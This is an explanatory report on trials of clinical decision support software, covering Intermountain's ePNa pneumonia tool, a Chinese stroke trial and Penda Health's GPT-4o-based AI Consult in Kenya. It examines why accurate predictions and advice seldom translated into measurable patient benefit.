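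The antibiotic advice depends on another score, DRIP, which estimates the risk that the bacteria are resistant to the usual drugs. Doctors reserve broad-spectrum antibiotics such as vancomycin for patients at higher risk. When a patient gets vancomycin, ePNa recommends a nasal swab for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, so that the pharmacy can stop the drug if the swab is negative.

Most of this is guideline logic that predates the software. Intermountain introduced a paper version in 1994, and studies published in 2001 and 2006 found lower mortality with paper-based methods, according to Veeva's *ePneumonia*. eCURB is only partly guideline logic, because its percentage risk of death almost certainly comes from a formula fitted to past patients.

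CheXED, a deep-learning model that reads chest X-rays, was later added to the tool. Its developers took part in the study described below, but Dean and colleagues cite the model where they explain how they identified patients whose scans showed pneumonia, so it probably helped select cases for the analysis and did not advise the treating doctors.

### The rollout across 16 hospitals

Intermountain introduced ePNa at 16 community hospitals in six groups, one group every two months from December 2017. This was a stepped-wedge schedule like SCREEN's, but the order was not random. Intermountain had promised priority to the comparison hospitals from an earlier study, in which patients at hospitals with ePNa had been less likely to die.

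| | Before ePNa | After ePNa |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 4,536 | 2,312 |
| Median age | 68 | 63 |
| Chronic heart disease | 35% | 27% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 31% | 23% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Treated at home | 29.2% | 46.9% |
| Sent straight to intensive care | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Antibiotics matched ePNa's advice | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 159 minutes | 151 minutes |

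The odds ratio for death, adjusted for age, severity and other illnesses, was 0.62 (plausible range 0.49 to 0.79). Intermountain Healthcare's *Electronic pneumonia decision support helps reduce mortality by 38% in community hospitals* attributes the lower mortality to the software, while Dean and colleagues write more cautiously that ePNa "was associated with" it.

### Did ePNa cause the fall in deaths?

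Patients after the rollout were five years younger and had fewer chronic illnesses. A state's population does not become five years younger in a year or two, even in Utah, which Dean and colleagues point out has the youngest and fastest-growing population of any American state. The change must have been in who came to these hospitals or who received a pneumonia diagnosis. Intermountain replaced its EHR before the rollout began, and if any hospitals switched during the 18-month baseline period, that could have altered how staff coded diagnoses.

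More diagnoses of mild cases, which may have lowered the death rate with COMPOSER without saving anyone, do not explain the lower rate with ePNa well. By a rough count from the rollout dates, an average group of hospitals had 42 pneumonia patients and 3.6 deaths a month before ePNa, and 35 patients and 1.7 deaths a month afterwards. Extra mild cases would not reduce the number of deaths. That number could fall if severe cases were no longer counted, for example because coders had begun to record them under another diagnosis.

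Based on the patients' characteristics, mortality was expected to fall from 7.8% to 6.4%, or 1.4 percentage points, but it fell by 3.8. The remaining 2.4 points represent about 55 deaths. Only about 155 more patients received the recommended antibiotics than would have at the old rate, and the first dose came less than nine minutes sooner on average. As with the stroke system, the measured improvement in care seems far too small to explain that difference. Better decisions about whom to admit might also have helped, but only for patients who were admitted to hospital or intensive care because of the software, and fewer patients went to either.

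The analysis also does little to separate ePNa's effect from other changes over time. Dean and colleagues' model has a term for the season but, unlike SCREEN's, none for the calendar period, so any steady fall in pneumonia deaths would look like an effect of ePNa. They repeated the analysis using only the six months before and after each hospital's start, when a slow trend would matter less, and the odds ratio was almost the same at 0.64. This check is useful, but it can't rule out a sudden change in the patients.

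Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients. If the others gained nothing from it, the odds of death among patients whose doctors did use it must have fallen by well over half. Use was 69% at the six larger hospitals and 36% at the ten small rural ones. The tool ends with a set of orders for an emergency physician, which suited the rural hospitals less well, according to Relias Media's *Decision support tool boosts outcomes for ED patients with pneumonia*. Dean and colleagues found that the fall in deaths was consistent across the six groups of hospitals, including one made up entirely of small rural hospitals. A larger fall where doctors used the tool more would have been good evidence for ePNa, but the rural group had so few deaths that the consistent fall is only a weak argument against it.

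There is better evidence that ePNa helped doctors send more people home. Among patients for whom it recommended home treatment, the share who went home rose from 49% to 67%. Dean and colleagues also cite two earlier cluster-randomized trials of pneumonia guidance without such software, and more patients went home in both. Neither trial found fewer deaths, though one excluded patients with severe pneumonia.

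Even this effect may be overstated, because discharges also rose from 15% to 24% among patients whom ePNa would have admitted, and the software's advice can't explain that rise. Dean reviewed 52 of these discharges and found that doctors had used ePNa in only 10, and that 20 of the patients had refused admission. Of all the patients who went home despite meeting ePNa's criteria for a ward bed, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of those for whom it recommended home treatment. The criteria therefore separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones well, whatever the tool's effect on overall deaths.

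Dean and colleagues describe the increase in home treatment as safe. Deaths among patients treated at home were 1.4% before ePNa and 2.0% after it. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 2.72, which does not suggest harm but does not rule it out.

### Crediting one part of a hybrid

Both systems had advantages that the kidney-injury alerts lacked. Effective treatments already existed, such as anticoagulants for strokes caused by atrial fibrillation and antibiotics for pneumonia. Care also had room to improve, because doctors omitted about 10% of the recommended steps for stroke and departed from the antibiotic advice for about 16% of pneumonia patients. The advice also specified a drug or a place of treatment, so a doctor who accepted it knew what to do next.

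None of those advantages requires a learned model. Zixiao Li, who led the stroke trial, nevertheless told NeurologyLive that its main lesson was that AI "can help us increase our performance measures". The intervention, which *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls "multifaceted", came with training for neurologists and a two-week introductory phase before the first patient joined. The trial compared hospitals that had the whole package with hospitals that had none of it, so the training, the scan reader, the classification of causes or the reminders about guidelines could each have produced most of the benefit.

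An earlier Chinese trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE-AIS, gave hospitals written protocols, a full-time quality coordinator, and monitoring with feedback, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The score for recommended stroke care also rose by a small but statistically significant amount in this trial, even though it used no learned model.

The scan reader helps only when it corrects a doctor, so high offline accuracy would not show how much it contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors identify the cause of the stroke correctly in 800 of 1,000 patients and the software in 850. The software is right and the doctor wrong in 100 cases, and the reverse is true in 50. Doctors accept the software's correction in half of the 100 cases and wrongly give up their own answer in 10 of the 50, so they identify the cause correctly in 40 more patients. If the cause changes the choice of drug for 40% of them,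 16 patients get a better prescription. Even if that halved a 4% risk of a new event, it would prevent about a third of one event per 1,000 patients, whereas GOLDEN BRIDGE II found about ten fewer events per 1,000.

The learned part could matter more than this at a hospital with no specialist to read the scan. It could also matter indirectly, if doctors paid more attention to guideline advice that came with a marked-up image of the patient's brain. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and ePNa's rollout provides even less evidence about deep learning, because the X-ray reader was not yet advising doctors.

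Another stroke trial, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, came closer to testing a learned reader by itself. Hospitals sent their emergency CT scans to software that looks for blockages in large arteries. The software processed scans from the start, but it sent alerts to doctors' phones only from a date set in advance for each hospital. The phone app also let the team view scans and message each other, so faster communication could account for some of any benefit. A similar design for GOLDEN BRIDGE II would give every hospital the same training and guideline rules. Doctors at half of the hospitals would enter the lesions and the cause of the stroke themselves, and the learned reader would supply them at the rest.

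## AI Consult in Kenya: a language model in primary care

AI Consult uses a general-purpose language model to review the patient's record and write advice, so it can cover almost any problem seen in a clinic, from a baby's fever to high blood pressure. The stroke and pneumonia systems each covered one illness, using rules written by specialists. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult for its clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. Physicians who reviewed the officers' notes found fewer errors when the officers had the tool, but a randomized trial published in June 2026 did not show that patients did better.

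### From decision trees to a language model

Penda had already tried rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its EHR in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although other quality work at the time also helped. The trees did little for the many conditions they didn't cover.

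*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, which ran only when the officer pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Each time an officer leaves a field such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarize Kenyan guidelines and give examples of each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds.

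If an officer diagnoses a cold in a two-year-old and prescribes an antibiotic, a red pop-up might explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses and suggest removing the drug. The officer has to acknowledge it but can keep the prescription. A yellow result only rings a small bell, which the officer may ignore, and a green one shows a tick.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by rewording the instructions. Early versions raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. These requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Penda also had to decide when to check the record. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

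### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues examined nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. For the rest, it ran in the background without showing them its output. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The table covers the main period, which began on March 1.

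| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (plausible range) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

By these numbers, the panel saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary by a diagnostic-quality group at the University of California San Francisco, suggests that such unusually high error rates may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also disagreed a great deal about whether a visit contained a treatment error. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but it means that what counted as an error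 depended partly on the reviewer.

A bigger problem is that the panel saw only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer looks the same to the panel as one who never asked. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, which would fit with the largest reduction being in history-taking errors. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that revising notes in response to one language model's feedback may also have improved the notes' ratings from another.

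Penda also telephoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39% of them. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers found treatment errors in about half of visits, but nearly all the patients Penda reached were recovering. Patients' reports may be a poor guide to treatment quality. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted those medicines.

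### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

At first, many clinicians carried on as before. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. It started at 35% to 40% in each.

Some of the causes were practical. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so Penda's engineers rewrote part of it. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, which was too late for any advice to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped. It told each clinician how their left-in-red rate ranked among their peers, and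 many were surprised by their rank.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably explains some of that increase, but the software had also become faster, and the plausible ranges for the two periods overlap.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. In the group that used it, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. The other group had no similar fall. Visits took longer with the tool, however, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

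Two deaths show why it mattered whether clinicians saw the alerts. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The software, running in the background, had raised several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool, which recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

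### Harmful advice and how often clinicians followed it

Korom and colleagues found no case in staff safety reports where the tool's advice had caused harm, but there were only 12 reports. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (March 2026), looked for harmful advice directly. They used records from July to September 2024, so they tested the older version with the button, whose instructions did not include Kenyan guidelines.

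Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which an officer asked for the most detailed kind of advice. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, including 37 that raised a major safety concern. Inappropriate medicines were the most common problem. In 50 responses, the model invented or misread information. For example, it interpreted "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

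Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, or 58%. The tool reduced a risk already present in the officer's own notes in only 118 of 547 cases, or 22%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than helpful guidance.

That comparison is probably misleading. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer can follow such advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow a helpful correction. Since officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits, harmful endorsements would have a higher adoption rate. The gap may reflect officers' tendency to stick with their plans more than any attraction to bad advice.

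Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite the same study as evidence that good average performance can obscure rare harm. The warning is fair, because 7.8% of the responses contained something potentially harmful even though 99% agreed with local guidelines. The study found no patients harmed by the advice, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the tool made patients safer overall.

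### The trial of 103 clinical officers

The trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the second version at all 16 clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Assigning officers was more practical than assigning patients, because an officer who had just read the model's advice about one child with diarrhoea would likely still remember it when seeing the next.

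The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning to a clinic with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and physicians decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no difference.

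### How the adjustment reversed the result

The raw totals can be misleading because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics and so may have had different underlying risks. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis trial, had a similar problem, but its groups differed mainly in when patients arrived.

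In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

The overall failure rate is still lower without the tool, because two thirds of the patients seen with it went to the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

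Individual officers can distort the total in the same way. If one officer with the tool had 20 treatment failures among 300 patients, the raw figures would count all 20 against the tool. The trial's statistical model would attribute some of those failures to the officer, because none of the other 51 officers with the tool had a similar failure rate.

Clustering by officer also makes the result less precise, as clustering by hospital did in the Chinese stroke trial. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

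$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per officer and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes of patients who share an officer. The planners expected about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.006. Even that small correlation would mean the 9,347 patients in the analysis provide only as much information as about 6,200 independent patients. Ignoring the correlation would have narrowed the plausible range to roughly 0.58 to 1.02, close to a statistically significant benefit that the data don't support.

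The adjusted result is the better estimate, because comparing officers in the same clinic is fairer than comparing groups with different mixes of clinics. But the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment, as it did in SCREEN, and each within-clinic comparison involves only about six officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

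### Better notes, but little change in prescribing

Physicians who did not know which clinical officers had the tool reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high as without it for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The tool made little measurable difference to what officers did. Among patients with a high fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (including no antibiotic where none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there was no clear change in malaria treatment or the care of malnourished children. These comparisons often included few patients,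 so the study could have missed moderate improvements.

Average spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the saving was 15 cents (plausible range 4 to 25 cents), while running the language model cost about 4 cents. That cost excludes building and maintaining the software, and the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, which is one possible reason diagnoses and plans looked better on paper when prescribing was much the same. A study in Nigeria provides more direct evidence that written notes can mislead reviewers. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback.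 A physician separately examined and treated the same patient. In the 491 visits where blinding worked properly, the physician later compared the two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the feedback helpful. University physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They detected no more disease with the feedback than without it.

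The model could use only what the health worker had typed. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the two plans. Health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

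The result may not apply to Penda, because these health workers had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers and the software was a prototype. But it is a good reason to be more cautious about treating the better notes in both Kenyan studies as evidence of better care.

### Red alerts in the trial

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20% of the 1,000 fully and 57% partly, and ignored the other 23% (232 alerts). The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the officer had followed some or all of the advice, so the panel apparently often considered partial compliance inadequate.

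The review covered only alerts that the software raised, so it could not show how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous plan. In the 2025 study, reviewers still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

### Possible explanations for the trial's result

The tool may have no effect on how patients fare over two weeks, but the trial can't rule out a useful benefit, because its planners designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few interventions in ordinary primary care could achieve. Detecting a reduction as small as the one the trial estimated would have taken roughly 40,000 patients.

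The researchers also suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement than at other clinics. This doesn't fit well with the 2025 study, in which reviewers found treatment errors in about half of visits. It's more likely that patients' outcomes had little room to improve, since treatment succeeded for 98% of patients in both groups. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have illnesses that go away by themselves. A patient wrongly given an antibiotic for a cold, for example, usually recovers anyway.

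Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. But a longer follow-up could show such a benefit only if the tool had led officers to diagnose or treat more patients with these conditions, and there was no sign that it had.

The comparison group may also have performed better than usual. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some officers in that group had probably just spent eleven weeks using the tool. If they had learned to avoid triggering its alerts, as the earlier results suggest, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

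Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, and stronger models were available before the trial ended. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five other models on 507 written cases from Kenyan nurses. The models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, while the clinicians, mostly junior doctors, averaged 2.86. OpenAI's o3 had the highest scores in most categories, but all five models scored similarly.

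A newer model would probably catch more errors and might earn more trust, since officers using the first version reported losing confidence in it when its advice did not suit their clinics. But officers fully followed only a fifth of red alerts, though most of those alerts were sound, and a better model would not fix that by itself. The trial added no coaching or incentives like those that accompanied the larger gains in 2025.

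AI Consult seems at least as likely to have had a small benefit that the trial could not detect as to have had none. Any benefit is probably smaller than the 23% reduction in odds that the adjusted result suggests, because the measured changes in treatment were slight.

### Why admissions and deaths would need over 100,000 patients

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than a return visit for a lingering cough, but they are rare in primary care. In the trial, 14 patients whose clinicians had the tool were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 patients whose clinicians did not. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but the plausible range ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could therefore have prevented more than half of these events or nearly doubled them.

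The result is imprecise mainly because there were only 31 events. Two outside academics ran simulations for the trial's sponsor and estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter from the comparison group's rate would require about 120,000 patients, even if each were assigned individually. The organizers decided not to extend the trial, which would have taken over two years to reach 100,000 patients at its existing pace of enrolment.

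Adding more patients per officer would also help less and less. If serious events clustered by officer as strongly as the planners assumed for treatment failure, 100,000 patients seen by the same 103 officers would give only about as much precision as 15,000 independent patients. A larger trial would need many more officers, and probably other clinic networks.

### Other randomized trials of language models

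Trials like this one are still unusual. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomized trials using real-world data. Some of the tools being tested have a different purpose from AI Consult. For example, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*).

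*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, from February 2026, reports a randomized trial of AMIE, a language model from Google, as an aid to general cardiologists. Cardiologists who used it made fewer errors, and reviewers preferred their assessments. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, such as a finding that was not in the heart scan results, but they usually noticed them. The trial measured the quality of assessments, which is closer to the review of notes in Kenya than to the count of treatment failures. In the San Diego sepsis trial, a language model gave emergency physicians feedback on their past cases. Recorded care also improved there, but deaths did not differ significantly.

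Other trials randomize clinicians or students but use written cases. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in 2025, had 92 physicians work through five simulated cases with or without GPT-4. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, from 2026, students chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. The odds ratio was 7.0, compared with 1.74 for better-rated diagnoses in the Kenyan trial. In practice, a clinical officer has to get the facts from the patient and type them in before the model can help, while a written case already includes the facts needed to solve it.

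## Why accuracy did not become benefit

Penda's language model gave mostly sound advice, and the kidney-injury rule was almost never wrong, but trials of both failed to show that patients did better. Recent reviews have found the same gap between accuracy and patient outcomes in general medicine, intensive care and primary care.

### How many systems reached a trial

Taj and colleagues looked for studies in general adult medicine where clinicians saw a learned system's output in time to act on it. Their search, which ran to May 2026, found 438 different records. Nine studies qualified, six of them randomized. Care processes improved consistently. For example, software that reads heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one was randomized, and its benefit was concentrated in patients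 the algorithm had rated high-risk. Taj and colleagues list this concentration among their reservations, although a real effect would probably produce it too, because an alert can help only the patients it is about.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients. Half the trials tested AI and the rest tested other decision support. Eight trials reported an improvement in at least one process outcome, such as how closely staff followed a protocol, and two reported fewer deaths.

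The evidence is weaker in primary care. For *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) screened 3,034 unique records and included 11 studies. Only four were experiments, and the reviewers rated all four at high risk of bias. The systems helped most with well-defined tasks such as screening and referral, but their effects on patients were small and inconsistent. No study reported how often clinicians overrode the software. The search ended in June 2025, so it missed the Kenyan trial.

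In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found six eligible studies among 5,987 citations. Three of the six reported better outcomes, including one with only 40 patients. Six is a small number, but the ratio makes trials look even rarer than they are, because a database search also returns editorials, reviews and papers on other subjects.

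In a much more positive review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) classed 40 of 54 randomized trials (74%) as positive. However, they counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a trial could be positive without improving anyone's health. They also included 22 trials of chatbots and adaptive apps, many of which coach patients directly. Results were mixed in the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, the group closest to a CDSS.

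### From a prediction to a death averted

A system that predicts an illness prevents deaths only if several other things also go right. The number of deaths it averts is roughly a product:

$$\text{deaths averted} = E \times f \times u \times a \times d - h$$

- $E$ is the number of monitored patients who will have the event, such as sepsis.
- $f$ is the share of them whom the system flags early enough to help.
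- $u$ is the share of flagged patients whom staff have not already recognized.
- $a$ is the share of those patients whom staff treat differently because of the alert.
- $d$ is how much the change in treatment lowers the risk of death.
- $h$ is the number of deaths that false alerts cause.

Here is an invented example, leaving out harm for the moment.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients monitored | 1,000 |
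| Patients who will have the event | 30 |
| Flagged in time (80%) | 24 |
| Not already recognized (half) | 12 |
| Treated differently (half) | 6 |
| Deaths averted (risk falls from 20% to 15%) | 0.3 |

If a better model raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, the system would avert 0.34 deaths instead of 0.30. Even a model that missed nobody would avert only 0.38. But if staff acted on every alert about an unrecognized patient, the system would avert 0.6 deaths with no change to the model.

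No realistic trial could detect the original benefit. If 20% of the 30 patients die without the system, there are 6 deaths per 1,000 patients without it and 5.7 with it. A trial would need about a million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis trial, had 60,055 in total. So a trial that finds no fall in deaths does not show that a system like this one is useless.

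The same arithmetic is a useful check on large reported benefits, such as those in SCREEN and the Chinese stroke trial, where the recorded changes in care were small.

The factors also affect one another. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but produces more false alerts, and staff may then respond to a smaller share of alerts. In the example, if sensitivity rises to 90% but the share of patients treated differently falls from 50% to 44%, the gain disappears. If the three extra patients the better model identifies are obvious cases that doctors have already spotted, the system still averts only 0.30 deaths.

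With a specificity of 90%, the system would produce 97 false alerts per 1,000 patients. If about one in every 320 false alerts led to a death, perhaps through an unnecessary drug or by calling a nurse away from someone sicker, the harm would cancel the benefit. A trial too small to detect the benefit would also be too small to detect this harm.

### Training data that record past care

Developers train a learned model on past patients' outcomes, which depend partly on how doctors treated them. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, relied partly on clinicians' orders. Such a model can flag most patients with sepsis and still avert almost no deaths, because staff have already recognized sepsis in nearly all the patients it flags.

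Effective care can also make a condition look less dangerous in patient records than it would be without treatment. Suppose nurses always hurry to patients whose blood pressure collapses, and most of those patients survive. A model fitted to their records may underestimate the risk that such patients would face without that quick response.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that if doctors have undertreated a group in the past, an accurate model will predict bad outcomes for that group. A doctor could then take the prediction as a sign that treatment is futile and withhold it again.

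### Other hospitals, late advice and missing treatments

A system can be less accurate at a new hospital, as the Leeds program was in Scotland. Even if it stays just as accurate, its benefit can shrink. For example, a hospital whose doctors already spot sepsis quickly has fewer unrecognized cases for the software to find.

Advice can also be right but too late, as many of the Epic model's alerts in Houston were. Sensitivity and AUROC usually don't reflect how early a warning comes, because one five minutes before the event can count the same as one five hours before.

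For kidney injury, the limiting factor was treatment. If treatment does not lower the risk, the product is zero whatever the other factors are. The Chinese stroke system had effective drugs to recommend. In Kenya, there were few bad outcomes to prevent.

### Good advice that clinicians do not use

SHAKED, a system built from several language models, ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department. A *Nature Medicine* study, summarized in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each hour of the shift. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

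If the odds of using the software fall by 28% an hour, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That fits the decline within shifts, although the department may also have become busier as each shift went on. But fatigue within a shift can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, as it did with the Leeds system. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors may also have learned where the software was useful. If so, some of the decline was sensible, and a hospital would gain little by pushing for higher use.

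Low use is not unusual. In one study that Gupta and colleagues reviewed, only a quarter of intensive care physicians said they regularly used a tool that predicted when patients could come off a ventilator.

Clinicians can also read good advice and not take it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases favour the model, but that doesn't explain why physicians working on the same cases gained so little from access to it.

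### Bad advice that clinicians follow

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested for it with deliberately biased models. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each. Every clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray.

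| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The loss from bad advice was about four times the gain from good advice. By these figures, a model without explanations would do more harm than good if it were biased for more than about one in five patients.

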